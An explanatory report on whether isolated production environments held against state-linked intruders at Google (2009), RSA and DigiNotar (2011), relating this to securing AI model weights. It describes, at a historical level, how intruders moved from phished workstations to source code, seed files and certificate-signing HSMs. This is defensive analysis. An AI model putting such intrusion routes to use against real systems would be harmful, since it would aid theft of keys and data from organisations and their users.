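# Whether isolated production environments held against state intruders in technology-firm breaches

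## What isolation means and how past breaches can test it

Many technology firms run their live services, and hold the cryptographic keys behind them, on systems separate from the machines where staff read email and open attachments. This isolation is meant to stop hackers working for a state from reaching what the company guards most, even if they break into its office network. Firms more or less expect such office break-ins from time to time. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, advises organisations to plan for them, because a large network has so many ordinary accounts and workstations that an intruder could probably take over at least one. The important question is how much further the intruder can go from there.

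Past breaches offer a way to test whether isolation holds against state intruders. Governments and security researchers have traced a number of intrusions at technology firms to states, from the 2009 breach of Google to the one that the networking company F5 disclosed in 2025. Public accounts of some of these intrusions describe where the intruders got to.

Whether isolation held now also matters for artificial intelligence, because anyone with a copy of an advanced model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, can run the model without the developer. Plans to protect weights from state attackers, including the upper security levels proposed by the research organisation RAND, rely on isolated environments much like the ones these intruders encountered.

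### The parts of a firm

At an imaginary company that runs payroll for other businesses, the staff's laptops, mailboxes, chat system and shared documents make up the corporate network. Customers use only a website, and the servers behind it calculate wages and send payments. Those servers are production, the systems that run the live service. They form an isolated production environment if the company's engineers can reach them only through separate accounts, machines or networks.

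A customer who logs in receives a session token, a piece of data that shows they have logged in and that works for anyone who steals it. The website accepts the token because the login service has signed it with a signing key, a secret that proves the token is genuine. An intruder who holds that key can forge a token for any customer without a password. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel that investigated major cyber incidents, calls such keys the crown jewels of a cloud provider.

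The payroll company puts its signing key in a key store, a system that holds secret keys for other systems. If the key store is an ordinary server with tight permissions, an intruder who gains control of it can copy the key and leave. The key store may instead be a hardware security module (HSM). NIST, the US standards agency, defines this in its glossary entry *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* as a physical device that safeguards keys and performs cryptographic processing. The login service sends in a token, the module sends back a signature, and the key stays inside. An intruder who can send requests to the module can still get forgeries signed, but only while the access lasts. When the Cyber Safety Review Board compared the large cloud providers, it listed isolated key storage, in HSMs or something similar, among the best practices it found.

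Program code is harder to isolate. The company keeps it in a source repository, where its programmers work all day from their laptops. A build system then turns the code into finished software and sends it to the production servers and to customers' computers. An intruder who alters the code or tampers with the build can therefore run their own instructions in production without ever logging in there. Microsoft guards this route separately. Its *Securing our future* (2024) reports that it cut the life of its programmers' access tokens to seven days. *Securing our future* (2025) reports that by April 2025 the company checked that a real person was present before changes to 81% of its production code branches.

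### Forms of separation, from weak to strong

The general name for all this is segmentation, which means dividing a network so that access to one part does not give access to another. CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes how intruders move through the older style of network that lacks it. They use one compromised machine as a base to look around and move on to the next, which is called lateral movement. If a company puts every server in its data centre into a single segment, any infected laptop may be able to reach all of them.

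The payroll company could start with firewall rules, which admit or block traffic based on its source, destination and connection type. NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, British-led guidance for industrial control systems, treats fixed rules like these as the minimum between two network zones. But if the rules let an engineer's laptop reach the payroll servers, they also let in anyone who has taken over the laptop.

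If an engineer has separate accounts for email and production, a stolen email password no longer opens the servers. Microsoft describes an older habit of using a single identity for development, test and production systems, which meant one theft could open all three. But an engineer who types both passwords on the same laptop can lose both to the same malware. Dedicated workstations, which are locked-down machines that staff use to administer production, are meant to prevent this. The NCSC says administrators should trust the machine they work from at least as much as the system they administer.

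Time-limited access addresses a different weakness, privileges that an account keeps while they are not in use. Under a just-in-time scheme, engineers have no production rights by default, request them for a job, and lose them afterwards. An intruder who steals an account between jobs gets very little. One who waits on the engineer's machine for an approved session may still be able to use that session, so time limits work best with the locked-down workstation.

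All of these controls depend on the system that verifies users' identities. Most companies have a central directory of accounts, and if production trusts the same directory as the office, an intruder who gains control of it can create a production administrator. If production has a separate identity system, controlling the office directory is no longer enough to do this. Microsoft advises customers to allow no implicit trust between the engineering, customer and operational parts of a cloud estate.

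Physical disconnection is the strongest form of isolation. No cable or radio link joins the system to anything else, and staff carry data in and out by hand. The payroll company could keep a backup of its master key on such a system, but not its website, which customers have to reach. A data diode, which is hardware that passes data in only one direction, is nearly as strong. The NCSC notes that a configuration mistake cannot reverse the flow.

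This ranking is rough, because a carelessly run identity system may protect less than a strict firewall, and firms normally use several of these measures at once. Firms also have to leave openings for administrators, new code, outgoing logs and error reports. CISA advises anyone choosing a form of segmentation to work out how an adversary could bypass it, and to monitor that route if they cannot close it.

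### Microsoft's production environment

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), which followed the theft of one of its signing keys, compares the company's production and corporate environments. Employees who enter production need a background check, a dedicated account, a secure workstation and a hardware login device, and they cannot use email, conferencing or the web there. The corporate environment also requires secure logins and devices but allows those tools, which Microsoft concedes expose staff to targeted phishing and token-stealing malware. For that reason, Microsoft's policy is that keys should not leave production.

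Separate IT teams run Microsoft's corporate network and the production network of its cloud platform, Azure, according to the company's technical documentation. Microsoft's *Identity and access management overview* states that engineers have no privileged access to production by default. They request it through a tool called Lockbox, which automatically rejects any request outside the engineer's role and passes the rest to a reviewer. Microsoft says this access usually lasts four to eight hours, then expires automatically. Exceptions include data-centre engineers, whom the Azure documentation lists as having persistent access to the environment, though not to customers' data.

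The secure workstation is a practical compromise. As Microsoft describes it, each administrator carries a single laptop with two compartments, one for administration and one for email and browsing. The underlying machine runs only approved software, gives its user no administrator rights and opens only a restricted set of websites. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025) put the number of hardened devices for reaching sensitive production systems at 98,000, which gives an idea of how many access points a company of this size has to allow.

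The work these descriptions cover is unfinished. In May 2024, Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024) still listed hardware protection for identity signing keys as a goal, and the company did not announce until that September that it had moved the keys for its main login services into HSMs. Two years later, Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) counts three of the programme's objectives as having reached their target, with three more close and twelve well advanced. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) gives a figure of 98.7% for "cross-boundary credential isolation", without defining the measure. The percentage is high, but an intruder needs only one route through what remains. Microsoft observes that the worst failures rarely come from one missing control and more often from several small gaps that an attacker can chain together.

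### Five outcomes

If a state group takes over a laptop at the payroll company, the outcome for each guarded asset will fit one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | At the payroll company |
|---|---|---|
| Held | The intruder was in corporate IT, and the investigation found no entry to the separated system | The group reads staff email for a month, and investigators find no trace of it on the payroll servers |
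| Crossed | The intruder entered the separated system | The group steals an administrator's session and logs in to the payroll servers |
| Leaked | The asset had left the separated system, and the intruder took it outside | An engineer once emailed a copy of the signing key to a colleague, and the group finds it in the mailbox |
| Not separated | The asset sat within ordinary reach of the corporate network | Any programmer's laptop can download the source code, and the group uses one to do so |
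| Not determined | The evidence does not settle what happened | Forged tokens appear, and the company no longer has the logs that would show how the key got out |

One breach can receive several labels. The group might download the source code, which the company had never separated, but never reach the payroll servers, whose isolation held. Entry through tampered software counts as crossed, as does entry through a login or the use of a key inside an HSM, even if the key never leaves the device. The difference between crossed and leaked matters for the remedy, because strengthening the boundary does not protect a key that is already outside it.

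The label "held" requires the most care because it depends on investigators finding no breach, and they can only find what the logs recorded. In the Microsoft key theft, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the company found no breach of the signing system's perimeter, even though the key had been stolen. The label also doesn't show that the intruders tried to cross the boundary. A group that wanted the chief executive's email, and got it, may never have tried to reach the payroll servers.

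### Evidence and the choice of cases

The strength of the evidence therefore depends largely on who investigated. The best evidence is a published investigation by outsiders. The Cyber Safety Review Board, for example, interviewed 20 organisations for its review, questioned Microsoft at length and was free to contradict the company in print. The next best is a company's own account backed by a named outside firm, usually a security company that the victim has hired. That firm may see the logs for itself, but the victim pays it and generally has a large say in what is published.

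A company's unsupported statement is the weakest grade of evidence. Microsoft published a probable explanation of its key theft in September 2023, told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November that the explanation was inaccurate, and corrected it publicly only the following March. Some unsupported statements still deserve more belief than others. A company loses money and reputation by admitting that its source code was stolen, so that admission is more believable than an accompanying assurance that the intruders touched nothing else. No grade of evidence makes up for missing records. Even with its access, the Board could not establish how the key was taken.

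A breach counts as a case here if the victim was a technology firm, a public account describes how far the intruder got, and someone has attributed the intrusion to a state or made a serious case for doing so. Requiring a public account skews the selection, because nobody can report an intrusion that went unnoticed, and a firm has little reason to publicize an attack that got no further than the mail server. Since an unknown number of successes and failures are missing, the share of boundaries that held among the known cases is not a success rate for isolation.

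This report excludes purely criminal breaches, even well-documented ones. Criminals mostly want money quickly and will often settle for whatever they can reach from the first few machines, so a production system that survives such an attack may not have been tested much. State groups can keep coming back. The Cyber Safety Review Board notes that researchers have tracked the group behind the Microsoft theft for more than 20 years, and that it had shown an interest in cloud providers and authentication keys before. A state group that steals for money still counts, because the report selects breaches by the attacker's sponsor rather than motive.

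## Google, 2009: source code and the login system

Google's security staff found intruders in the company's network in mid-December 2009. Google disclosed the breach a month later, which was unusual at the time. Its *A new approach to China* (2010) confirmed a targeted attack on its corporate infrastructure, originating in China, and the theft of intellectual property that it did not identify. It also reported that the intruders had gained limited access to two Gmail accounts and that at least 20 other large companies had been targets. The campaign became known as Operation Aurora, after a word in the attackers' code.

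Google did not directly accuse the Chinese government in 2010, but its *Meet the hackers keeping you safe online* has since called Aurora a nation-state attack. Andy Ellis, who was security chief at Akamai, another victim, reached the same view in *9 Years After* (2019), citing leaked diplomatic cables that blamed government operatives and hackers recruited by the Chinese government. Google's threat researchers also told the Cyber Safety Review Board that they had linked the Aurora attackers to the group behind the 2023 Microsoft key theft.

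### The break-in

Most of the detail about the intruders' route comes from one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the investigation, who spoke to the New York Times. *Cyberattack on Google Said to Hit Password System* (Markoff, 2010) reports that the attack began with an instant message to a Google employee in China. The employee clicked a link to a malicious website, which gave the intruders control of the employee's computer. From there they reached the computers of a group of software developers at Google's headquarters in California, and eventually took control of a source repository the group used.

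The source said the intruders stole the code of Gaia, the system that let users and employees sign in once for email and most other Google services. They seemed to know the names of Gaia's developers already, and may have found them in Google's internal staff directory, Moma, which they also had access to. The theft took less than two days. The intruders copied the code to machines at Rackspace, a Texas hosting company, and it is not publicly known whether the code went anywhere else from there.

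Google declined to comment on this account, but parts of it have since gained support. In a 2022 documentary, summarised in Android Authority's *Here are the craziest stories from the new Hacking Google documentary* (2022), Google also traced the attack to a link in a message to one employee. The company later told the Cyber Safety Review Board that the group was interested in login source code. Neither statement confirms that the intruders took Gaia's code, but both make the newspaper's source more believable.

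Evidence from other victims shows more clearly how the intruders spread from one computer to others. *"Aurora" Response Recommendations* (2010), by Alex Stamos, a partner at the security firm iSEC Partners, describes a pattern common to several victims the firm worked with. The attackers used credentials stored on the first machine to gain higher privileges on the corporate Windows network. They then targeted the central directory of accounts to copy its password database and crack it. They could use the cracked passwords to log in through the company's VPN, the gateway employees use for remote work, and look like ordinary staff. Every victim iSEC worked with had antivirus software, but it did not stop any of these steps.

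Nobody has published whether Google's intruders followed each of these steps. Android Authority reports that the security team removed all employees from the network and reset every password. This suggests that the intruders had gained access to many accounts, or that Google could not tell which accounts they had accessed.

### What separated the source code from staff computers

Very little protected the source code at most of the companies whose set-up is known. In March 2010 the security company McAfee published a study of how firms stored their source code. McAfee's chief technology officer, George Kurtz, told the trade magazine CIO that source repositories were poorly protected and monitored. Companies set them up so that programmers around the world can work on the same code, which also gives an attacker several ways in.

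McAfee examined Perforce, the repository software Google used, and found that it sent passwords across the network unencrypted, let anonymous users create accounts and ran with more privileges than it needed. Perforce (2010) replied that McAfee had tested a trial version, which ships with its security switched off. It added that McAfee had not shown that these weaknesses played any role in the attacks.

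The weaknesses in the repository software probably made little difference. Stamos told CIO that the attackers did not need to break into the repositories because they had taken over engineers' computers that already had access. Perforce similarly said that the intruders had posed as legitimate users, and that its product was not designed to stop anyone who had got that far.

How much each computer could access mattered more. According to a paper by a Google employee, cited by CIO, 8,000 engineers had access to a single Perforce server holding about 600 gigabytes of data. Stamos thought most engineers had access to far more than they needed, so a few infected machines were enough to collect a great deal.

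Google's source code therefore gets the label "not separated". Markoff also reports that the intruders needed sophisticated techniques to get from the developers' computers into the repositories. Google may have had some internal barrier there, but the repositories were still reachable from the corporate network. The staff directory was not separated either, which is normal, since employees need it to look each other up.

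Akamai, which delivers web content for other companies, was at least as exposed. Ellis writes that the attackers took over a domain administrator account, which controlled the company's Windows network, and could then enter any system they wanted. Akamai's systems were "not separated", and at that time anyone on the network had access to everything. The attackers reached the system they were after, but luck kept the loss small because the data they wanted did not exist.

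For Adobe, the outcome is "not determined". Press reports name it as a target but do not describe how it kept its code. Kurtz said only that attackers had downloaded code in some cases. Stamos also lists stolen administrator credentials as a way the attackers got into production systems, but does not name a victim. Some companies' production boundaries may well have failed during Aurora without outsiders hearing of it.

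### Gmail and the surveillance database

Google believed that one of the attackers' main goals was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, but that they had failed. In the two accounts they reached, they saw only subject lines and account information such as the creation date. Google also discovered that outsiders had routinely been reading the mail of dozens of other activists and their supporters. It said this did not involve a breach at Google and blamed phishing or malware on the users' own computers.

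If this is right, the intruders did not access the contents of anyone's mail through Google. But Google did not explain how the intruders got the account information and subject lines, which must have come from the live service or an internal tool that could query it.

According to The Japan Times (2013), current and former US officials said the intruders had accessed a database with years of information about American surveillance targets. It included court orders to monitor Gmail accounts, so it could have shown China which of its agents the US was watching. Google's 2010 statement had not mentioned any such database. The two reports may be connected, because a system for answering court orders might also return the kind of account summary that Google described, but this is a guess.

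The officials did not say whether the database was in production or accessible from staff members' ordinary computers, so its outcome is "not determined". The outcomes for the live mail service and the keys that protected users' logins are also "not determined". Markoff reports that the intruders do not appear to have stolen Gmail passwords, but no public account establishes whether they reached the keys.

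### Why the login code was worth stealing

Google's briefing to the Cyber Safety Review Board is the best indication of what the group was looking for. The group wanted to find the source code for account logins and the engineers who worked on it. It also wanted to learn how organisations deploy their login systems to production, and where and how they manage the keys for login cookies (session tokens stored in a web browser). The Board was describing the group's interests in general, so the intruders may not have pursued all of them at Google in 2009.

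This information is almost a plan for attacking an isolated production environment. Suppose a state group steals the login code of the payroll company from the previous section. The code shows what a valid session token contains and how the website checks it, so the group could forge tokens as soon as it got the signing key. The code may also show which server holds the key, and it may contain flaws that the company has not yet found or fixed. Kurtz told Markoff that a repository listing unpatched bugs was about the best thing an attacker could find.

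Knowing how code gets into production would also help the group tamper with it before it gets there. Independent experts told Markoff that the intruders might have meant to plant a back door in Gaia and let Google install it in its own data centres. The experts thought this would have been remarkably difficult, particularly once Google knew about the theft.

The group can use the staff directory to identify the few employees at the payroll company who can approve a change to the login system or handle its keys, and to send them convincing messages.

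None of this requires the intruder to enter production. A company can truthfully report that its live systems held and still have lost much of what the next attacker needs. Resetting passwords does not undo the loss, because a stolen design stays useful to an attacker until the company changes it. The group's suspected role in the Microsoft key theft fits this pattern, though nobody has shown that anything it learned in 2009 helped.

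### What Google rebuilt

Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker (2022), has called Aurora a story about "how we got it wrong". Google did not publish its new design all at once, but the Board's review covers the main changes. Google's *A more secure alternative*, a 2024 sales paper aimed at Microsoft's customers, adds some detail.

The most important change was to the session tokens. In the usual design, a service accepts any token with a valid signature. Google now gives each token a unique identifier and records it in a database when it issues the token. According to Google, the service that receives a user's request passes the token to a central identity service, which checks whether it issued that token. If so, the identity service returns a short-lived ticket that works only inside Google's production environment.

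A forged token has no entry in the database, so it fails even if its signature is valid. A thief who stole the key would also need to add a false entry or tamper with the identity service, and either would mean breaking into production.

Google uses these recorded tokens as much as possible, but the Cyber Safety Review Board notes that the method does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's login. Where Google still uses tokens without a database record, it has made them expire sooner. It has also automated key rotation, the regular replacement of old keys with new ones, wherever it can, so an intruder has less time to find and use a key.

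The database does not help against someone who copies a genuine token from an employee's browser, because Google did issue that token. Google has announced a standard to address this by tying a login session to one device's hardware, so a copied token won't work on another machine.

Google now also requires all employees to log in with security keys, small hardware devices that prove the user's identity to the genuine website. If an employee types a password into a fake login page, the attacker can't use it without the device.

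Through its BeyondCorp programme, Google also stopped trusting users just because they were on its internal network. Staff can work from any network without a VPN, and access to each system depends on the person and the device. Akamai made a similar change over nine years. Ellis says that, as a result, an intruder who takes over an employee's access gets only the tools available to that employee.

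This closes the route attackers took when they cracked a password, logged in through the VPN and then moved around the network. It would help less against intruders who had already reached the right developer's computer, as those at Google reportedly did. The login system's developers need its code, and someone who controls their computers can act as them. The published changes do more to make stolen code and keys less useful than to prevent the theft of code from a developer's computer.

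### The new design against later state attackers

There is little public evidence of how well Google's design has worked. The Board presents it as good practice, but based its description on a briefing by Google and did not test the system. Google's sales paper has no record of attempts against it. The evidence for hardware keys is slightly better, since the journalist Brian Krebs reported in 2018, in an article listed by Security Boulevard, that they had neutralised phishing of Google's employees.

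State hackers have compromised Google staff computers since 2009. In January 2021, Google exposed a North Korean campaign in which hackers posed as security researchers, gained the trust of real ones and sent them to malicious websites. Android Authority reports that two of Google's computers were among those compromised. Its account mentions no further spread, as one would expect if the new design worked. But a short summary of Google's own documentary is not enough to establish that it did, so the outcome is "not determined".

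The largest known state operation against Google's data after Aurora bypassed the login system. In 2013 the German broadcaster DW reported that the US National Security Agency and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were intercepting data on fibre-optic cables used by large American internet companies, including Google. According to a secret document from that January, about 181 million records had been collected in the previous 30 days, ranging from details about emails to text, audio and video. If the cables count as outside Google's production environment, this case should be labelled "leaked". An agency that taps a cable needs no token or employee's laptop, so none of the login changes would have stopped it. The defence is to encrypt the traffic between data centres.

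## RSA and DigiNotar, 2011: key stores on inner networks

The intruders in Operation Aurora copied the code of Google's login system. In 2011, other intruders went after the secrets that such systems depend on, at RSA and DigiNotar. RSA, an American security company, made login tokens for banks, governments and defence contractors, and the intruders took a file of secret material from it. DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued the certificates that let a browser tell a real website from a fake one. The intruders there apparently took no key, but they used the company's keys to sign at least 531 fraudulent certificates.

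### How a copied seed defeats a SecurID token

RSA's main product, SecurID, was a key fob with a small screen. Each fob contains a clock and a seed, which is a secret number unique to that fob. At short intervals, typically once a minute, the fob combines the seed with the time and displays the result as a numeric code:

code = F(seed, time)

The function F scrambles its inputs so thoroughly that nobody can work back from the codes to the seed. The customer's login server holds a copy of the seed. When the employee types in the code, the server does the same calculation and lets them in if the two codes match.

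Everyone knows the time, so only the seed makes the code hard to predict. Anyone with a copy of the seed can calculate the right code for any minute without touching the fob. The fob keeps working, so its owner notices nothing.

A thief still needs to know which seed belongs to which person. CRN's *RSA Hacked; SecurID Customers At Risk?* explains that SecurID also asks for a password, so the thief has to get that too. This probably explains why RSA, in the open letter disclosing the theft in March 2011, said it was confident that the stolen information did not allow a successful direct attack on its customers, but warned that it could weaken SecurID as part of a broader attack.

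Seeds are also harder to isolate than a website's signing key, which never has to leave its hardware security module (HSM). The fob and the customer's server must both hold the seed, so the manufacturer has to export it at least once.

### From a junk folder to the seeds

According to RSA's account, summarised in Virus Bulletin's *RSA gives insight into anatomy of attack on its systems* (2011), the intruders first gathered public information about employees, much of it from social media, and chose whom to email. Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA hackers exploited Adobe Flash vulnerability* gives RSA executive Uri Rivner's description of the emails. The intruders sent two versions to two groups of staff over two days, with a spreadsheet titled "2011 Recruitment Plan". eWeek's *RSA Executive Reveals More SecurID Breach Details* reports that Rivner later said only four people received them. The mail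 system had put the message in the junk folder, but one of the four opened it.

The spreadsheet exploited an unknown flaw in Adobe Flash and gave the intruders remote control of the computer. Virus Bulletin reports that they then gained higher privileges and moved on to more valuable systems. They packed the files they wanted into password-protected archives, sent these to a hacked server outside RSA, and collected them there.

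This account omits the details that matter most here: where RSA kept the seeds, what separated them from an ordinary employee's computer, and which login or connection the intruders used to get across. RSA's letters to its customers in March and June 2011 also omit them.

Two former executives gave more detail ten years later on the podcast Malicious Life. Dave Castignola, then a vice-president, said that an employee noticed an odd stream of data leaving RSA's servers and shut down production while the transfer was still running. By then about half of the file had gone. In the second part, Cybereason's *RSA Breach*, Castignola added that RSA had a tool to stop encrypted data from leaving, but the intruders had got round it by corrupting it.

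The shutdown may mean that the seeds were in production and that the intruders had crossed a boundary to reach them, or the employee may have switched off everything within reach. RSA might have had a strict boundary with one bad exception, hardly any boundary, or a spare copy of the seeds somewhere it should not have been. The company's statements fit all three, so the outcome for the seed store is "not determined". Those statements are also the weakest grade of evidence, because RSA published no outside investigation to support them.

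### Could the thieves read the file?

Sam Curry, who was RSA's chief technology officer, told the podcast that they probably could not. The stolen file was encrypted, and at first RSA did not know whether the intruders had taken the key. About five weeks later, the intruders attacked again. Curry said they failed only because RSA's systems were still shut down, not because its security had improved. In October, RSA found evidence that they had come back for the key, which meant they had never had it. Curry now calls the breach "probably a non-event".

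This is hard to reconcile with what RSA told its customers in June. In a letter reprinted in Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks*, executive chairman Art Coviello confirmed that someone had used the stolen information in an attempted attack on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. According to iTnews' *RSA attacked by two groups*, Coviello said again in October, the month of Curry's discovery, that the information had played a part in one attack.

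Coviello's version is more believable. RSA had strong reasons not to admit that its product had helped someone attack a defence contractor, and when it did, it offered to replace nearly all of the 40 million tokens in use. Curry's version makes the company look better, and he did not describe the evidence for it when he told it on a podcast made with Cybereason, his current employer. Both versions could be true if the intruders took something useful besides the encrypted file, but neither man has said that they did.

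### The attempt on Lockheed Martin

Lockheed Martin found an intruder in its network in May or early June 2011. Steve Adegbite, its director of cybersecurity, described the case at a conference two years later. Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013) reports that the intruder logged in with the valid credentials of someone at a business partner, including that person's SecurID token. Threatpost's *How the RSA Attackers Swung and Missed at Lockheed Martin*, which covers the same talk, adds that the attackers had RSA's seed database and had broken into one of Lockheed's suppliers.

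That combination would make sense, because the supplier's computers could provide a username and password and the seeds could provide the code. But it does not prove that the seeds were readable, since an intruder who controls a supplier's computer may also be able to capture a code as the user types it.

Lockheed's security team first took the intruder for a new member of the department. But the intruder kept trying to open things the account had no access to, and sought data unrelated to the account owner's job. The team watched for a while and then shut the intruder out. Adegbite said that Lockheed lost no information, partly because its systems block even logged-in users from data they have no valid reason to see. Lockheed is the only source for this. If it is right, the forged login gave the intruder only one outside partner's access, which was not enough to take any information.

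### Who attacked RSA

RSA blamed a state but did not name it. Cluley's *Security firm RSA blames nation state for attack on its servers* quotes Coviello as saying that two groups from one country took part, "one supporting the other". According to iTnews, RSA said it lacked the forensic evidence to be more specific. Curry has since said that the staff were fairly sure from the start that the first group was in China. Its members' working hours were almost exactly 12 hours offset from RSA's, and they took regular lunch breaks.

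Working hours are easy to fake, but better support for blaming China came in March 2012. Breaking Defense's *China Attacked Internet Security Company RSA* (2012) reports that General Keith Alexander, the head of US Cyber Command, told a Senate committee that China was responsible. He presumably relied on intelligence that outsiders cannot check. He also described the loss as some of RSA's "underlying software", which is not how RSA described it, so what was stolen remains a little unclear.

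### DigiNotar's defences

The DigiNotar breach is much better documented. When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to its encryption key and is signed by a company called a certificate authority. Browsers come with a list of trusted authorities, which in 2011 included DigiNotar. Any authority on the list could sign for almost any site, so someone who could use DigiNotar's signing keys could pose as Google. DigiNotar also issued certificates for Dutch public services, including tax, vehicle registration and citizens' logins.

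*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) is the Dutch security firm Fox-IT's reconstruction of the breach. DigiNotar hired Fox-IT, but within days the Dutch government took control of DigiNotar and the interior ministry took over leading the investigation. The team copied the disks of 265 systems. The report is the best grade of evidence because it is a published investigation by outsiders, though the team had limited time and left some machines unexamined.

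DigiNotar divided its network into 24 segments, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues judged that the layout of the zones matched best practice. The public web servers sat in an outer zone. Customers' requests for certificates waited in a second zone until a service in the innermost network, called Secure-net, collected them, so no machine further out had to open a connection inwards. Secure-net contained the HSM that held the signing keys and eight servers that ran the certificate software.

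Physical protection was stricter still. Staff needed an electronic card to enter an outer room, went through a pair of interlocked doors, then had to pass a hand scanner and enter a PIN. Two people had to approve each certificate. An authorised employee had to insert a smartcard and type another PIN before the HSM would use a key.

The firewall between the segments was less strict. Many of its 156 rules were exceptions that let traffic pass from one segment to another. Some workstations could reach both the customer records in the office network and the certificate servers in Secure-net. SANS's *DigiNotar SSL Incident Response Report*, which summarises Fox-IT's interim findings, notes that all the certificate servers belonged to a single Windows domain, a group of machines with shared accounts. One username and password gave access to all of them, and the password was easy to crack.

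### From the public website to the certificate servers

On 17 June 2011, the intruder broke into two of DigiNotar's public web servers, which ran outdated software with known flaws. A file on one of them contained the username and password for a database server in the office network. The firewall allowed database traffic between the two machines, and by the end of the day the intruder was active on the database server.

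The intruder took another two weeks to get into Secure-net. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that the intruder was still scanning for a way out of the office network on 29 June. The first trace inside Secure-net is another scan, early on 1 July, from a workstation that staff used for the tax authority's certificates. The investigators did not examine this workstation, so their otherwise detailed account does not show exactly how the intruder crossed the last boundary. The intruder may have used one of the firewall's exceptions together with a stolen password, since the team found an administrator's password on a hacked web server, scrambled in a way that was easy to crack.

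By that night, the intruder was using an administrator account that controlled all the certificate servers. These servers had no direct connection to the internet, and on 4 July the firewall blocked 54 outbound connection attempts from one of them, some to the intruder's machine. But the firewall let the certificate servers open web connections to the public web servers, which the intruder already controlled. By relaying traffic through those, the intruder could move files in and out of the certificate servers and see their desktops remotely.

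This report therefore labels the boundary around the certificate servers "crossed". The intruder bypassed the doors and the hand scanner, and the firewall could not protect the servers from attacks over connections it permitted. DigiNotar needed some of these connections because it sold certificates through a website and had to get requests in and finished certificates out. Fox-IT later advised physically disconnecting vital systems wherever possible, which would have meant giving up some of this automation.

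### What the HSM prevented

Once the intruder controlled the certificate servers, the HSM was the only remaining safeguard. The intruder first tried to get a certificate signed on 2 July, experimented with the certificate software for several days, and made the first false certificates on 10 July, 283 in all that day. Two more batches of 124 each followed, the second on the morning of 20 July, a day after DigiNotar discovered the breach. DigiNotar said this last batch duplicated the previous one and that it had already taken steps to stop the certificates from getting out.

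The HSM seems to have kept its keys from being copied, as it was designed to do. Hoogstraaten and colleagues reported no sign that a key had left it, but they could not check its logs, which the device erased whenever it was switched off. The intruder did not need to take a key, because the HSM signed whatever the certificate servers submitted. The intruder also bypassed the two-person approval, which took place in a separate application, by sending requests directly to the certificate software.

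The smartcards could have stopped this, since the HSM could not use a key until someone had activated it with a smartcard. But a certificate authority must also regularly publish an updated list of the certificates it has cancelled, signed with the same key. On six of the eight servers, the software produced these lists automatically, which meant that DigiNotar had left the keys active. The intruder could therefore use them at night, with no staff present.

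DigiNotar ran a separate certificate authority for CCV, a company that handles card payments in shops. The intruder took over that server too and installed password-cracking tools on it, but according to DigiNotar, the smartcard for the CCV key stayed in a vault throughout the breach. Investigators could rule out only this one of DigiNotar's authorities as a source of false certificates, which suggests that the others might have been protected if their keys had been stored the same way.

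Under the definitions used here, the active keys were "crossed" and the CCV key "held", though the evidence for "held" is weaker. DigiNotar had no written record of when anyone used the smartcards, and the CCV server's log, which shows no activity in the period, was on a machine the intruder controlled. Comparing the keys is still useful because the intruder controlled both kinds of server to the same degree. The CCV key was out of reach because using it required a card that was not connected to anything.

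### The users in Iran

DigiNotar found the breach on 19 July, when staff repaired a routine test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records. It revoked the false certificates it could find and by the end of the month believed it had contained the problem. It had missed a certificate valid for every Google site, and a later search of its certificate software did not find it either. The intruder had deleted or altered records in that software, and investigators eventually recovered the certificate's serial number from a deleted file.

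On 28 August, a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning from Google's Chrome browser on a support forum. Chrome made an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites, and it had rejected a certificate that other browsers accepted. Someone had been redirecting people in Iran to fake Google sites, where the attacker could capture their passwords and read their mail.

The size of this attack is known fairly well because many browsers check with the issuing company that a certificate is still valid. DigiNotar's server confirmed the Google certificate as valid 654,313 times, to 298,140 different internet addresses. About 95% of the requests came from Iran, and a sample of the rest came mainly from services that disguise a user's location. Hoogstraaten and colleagues caution that addresses are only a rough guide to the number of people, since several people can share one and some older browsers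 don't make the check. They estimate that there were approximately 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran.

### Lone hacker or state?

Nobody has proved that a state was behind the DigiNotar breach. The intruder left a personal message in a script on one of the certificate servers. It included a Persian phrase that had also turned up after a breach that March at Comodo, another certificate company. An Iranian who claimed to work alone had taken responsibility for the Comodo breach. In September 2011, someone using the name ComodoHacker posted a claim of responsibility for DigiNotar too. *DigiNotar (2011)*, an entry by the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, lists that post among its references.

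This claim has some support. ComodoHacker signed a program with the false Google certificate, which requires its private key, so this person was either the intruder or in contact with the intruder. The intruder also once forgot to use a relay, which exposed the IP address of a home broadband line in Iran for five seconds. The tools are inconclusive evidence. International Business Times' *DigiNotar Hackers Used 'Advanced Tools' for Intrusion, Report Says* quotes Fox-IT's interim view that some looked amateurish while others were very advanced.

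The case for state involvement rests on how the false Google certificate was used. Such a certificate works only if victims' traffic reaches a fake Google site, and someone redirected users across 143 separate networks. A government could order internet providers to cooperate with this. An ordinary thief would have little use for the mail of so many Iranians, but a government watching its opponents might want all of it.

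However, Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought the traffic suggested that the attackers were feeding false answers to the servers that look up website addresses, rather than controlling the providers' equipment, because the requests came in sharp peaks. An outsider can sometimes do this without any provider's help. The investigators also distinguished the "intruder" who broke into DigiNotar from the "attacker" who spied on the users. A lone hacker may have broken in and handed the certificate to people working for the state. DigiNotar is therefore a plausible state case, but its attribution is much weaker than RSA's.

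### Copying a key and using it in place

Someone who copies a key can use it anywhere, unobserved, for as long as other systems accept it, even after the victim has repaired its network. This is also why a stolen Microsoft signing key was so useful to the intruders who had it in 2023. The only remedy is to replace the secret wherever it is in use, which for RSA meant offering new tokens to customers worldwide.

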